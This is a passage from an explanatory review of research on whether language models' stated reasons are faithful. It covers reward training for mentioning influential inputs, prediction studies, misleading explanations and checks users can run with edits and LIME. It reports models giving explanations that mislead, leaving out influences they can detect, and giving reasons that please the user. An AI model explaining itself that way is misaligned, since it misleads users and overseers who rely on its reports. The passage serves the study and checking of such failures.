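Cheah and colleagues added random words to the text and rewarded two models with 8 billion parameters when their stated reasons mentioned an addition that influenced the answer or omitted one that didn't. Training raised the correlation between an addition's influence and its mention in the reasons from close to 0 to as much as 0.664. The training tasks combined sentence-pair classification with questions about social situations. The improvement carried over to new tasks, but only weakly or not at all to a different kind of addition, such as a user's stated opinion.

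In a separate experiment, models were trained to predict whether an addition would change their answer. Their predictions became fairly accurate, with correlations above 0.66, but the models still did not mention those influences when asked to explain their answers. A model that omits an influence from its explanation may therefore still have information about it.

### Do stated reasons predict the next answer?

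The strongest evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on descriptions of patients, employees and others, and on moral dilemmas. A model first answered a yes-or-no question about one case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure was

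gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Giving reasons raised accuracy by 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. A rise from 0.70 to 0.79, for example, would be a gain of 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that people also predicted better with such explanations, though the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the new cases.

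Another model's reasons supplied about nine tenths of this benefit, so much of it did not require self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's reasons with those of an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. The models' own reasons were consistently better, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that another model's reasons lack.

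In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the reasons were so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading them. For example, GPT-5.2 was given a choice between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of avoiding active intervention, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

### The case for and against

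Stated reasons can describe meaning and context, such as the sarcasm in "a triumph". They can also cite missing evidence. For example, a model might label an email suspicious because it is supposedly about an order but gives no order number. Attribution methods usually score only the words that are present, and even an accurate score for "order" would not show that the number was missing.

The freedom of prose also makes stated reasons harder to check. Madsen and colleagues see no grounds for trusting free-form reasons more than the word lists and rewrites they could test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may give a coherent but misleading reason because it tends to produce answers that please the user or because it has made something up. The paper also argues that existing tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions that do not hold for stated reasons.

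Attribution scores can be used to partly check a model's stated reasons. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses a version of LIME to find which input words affected the answer and which affected the explanation. A mismatch is a warning, but it may come from errors in LIME. An explanation that cites sarcasm, for example, also need not depend on the same words as the label to the same degree.

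### What an outside user can check

Someone who sees only a model's text output can still run the three tests. The first step is to ask for the original label several times in new sessions, because a label that varies by itself will appear to respond to edits. They can also ask for the label without reasons, in case asking for reasons changes it. When removing cited words, they should also test removing the same number of other words for comparison.

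A user can often test a stated reason by predicting how an edit to the text will affect the label. If a review was labeled negative because the writer looked at their watch, then changing that remark to "I never looked at my watch" should change the label, while replacing "a triumph" with "a film" should not. To check for omitted reasons, the user has to change something absent from the stated reasons, such as an email's sender name or mail server. The user can also apply LIME by recording the label for each altered text, but Tan and colleagues estimate that LIME or SHAP needs 100 to 1,000 requests per decision.

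These checks can prove that a stated reason is wrong or incomplete, but not that it is complete. Anna would discover that the filter relies on the mail server only if she thought to change the server.
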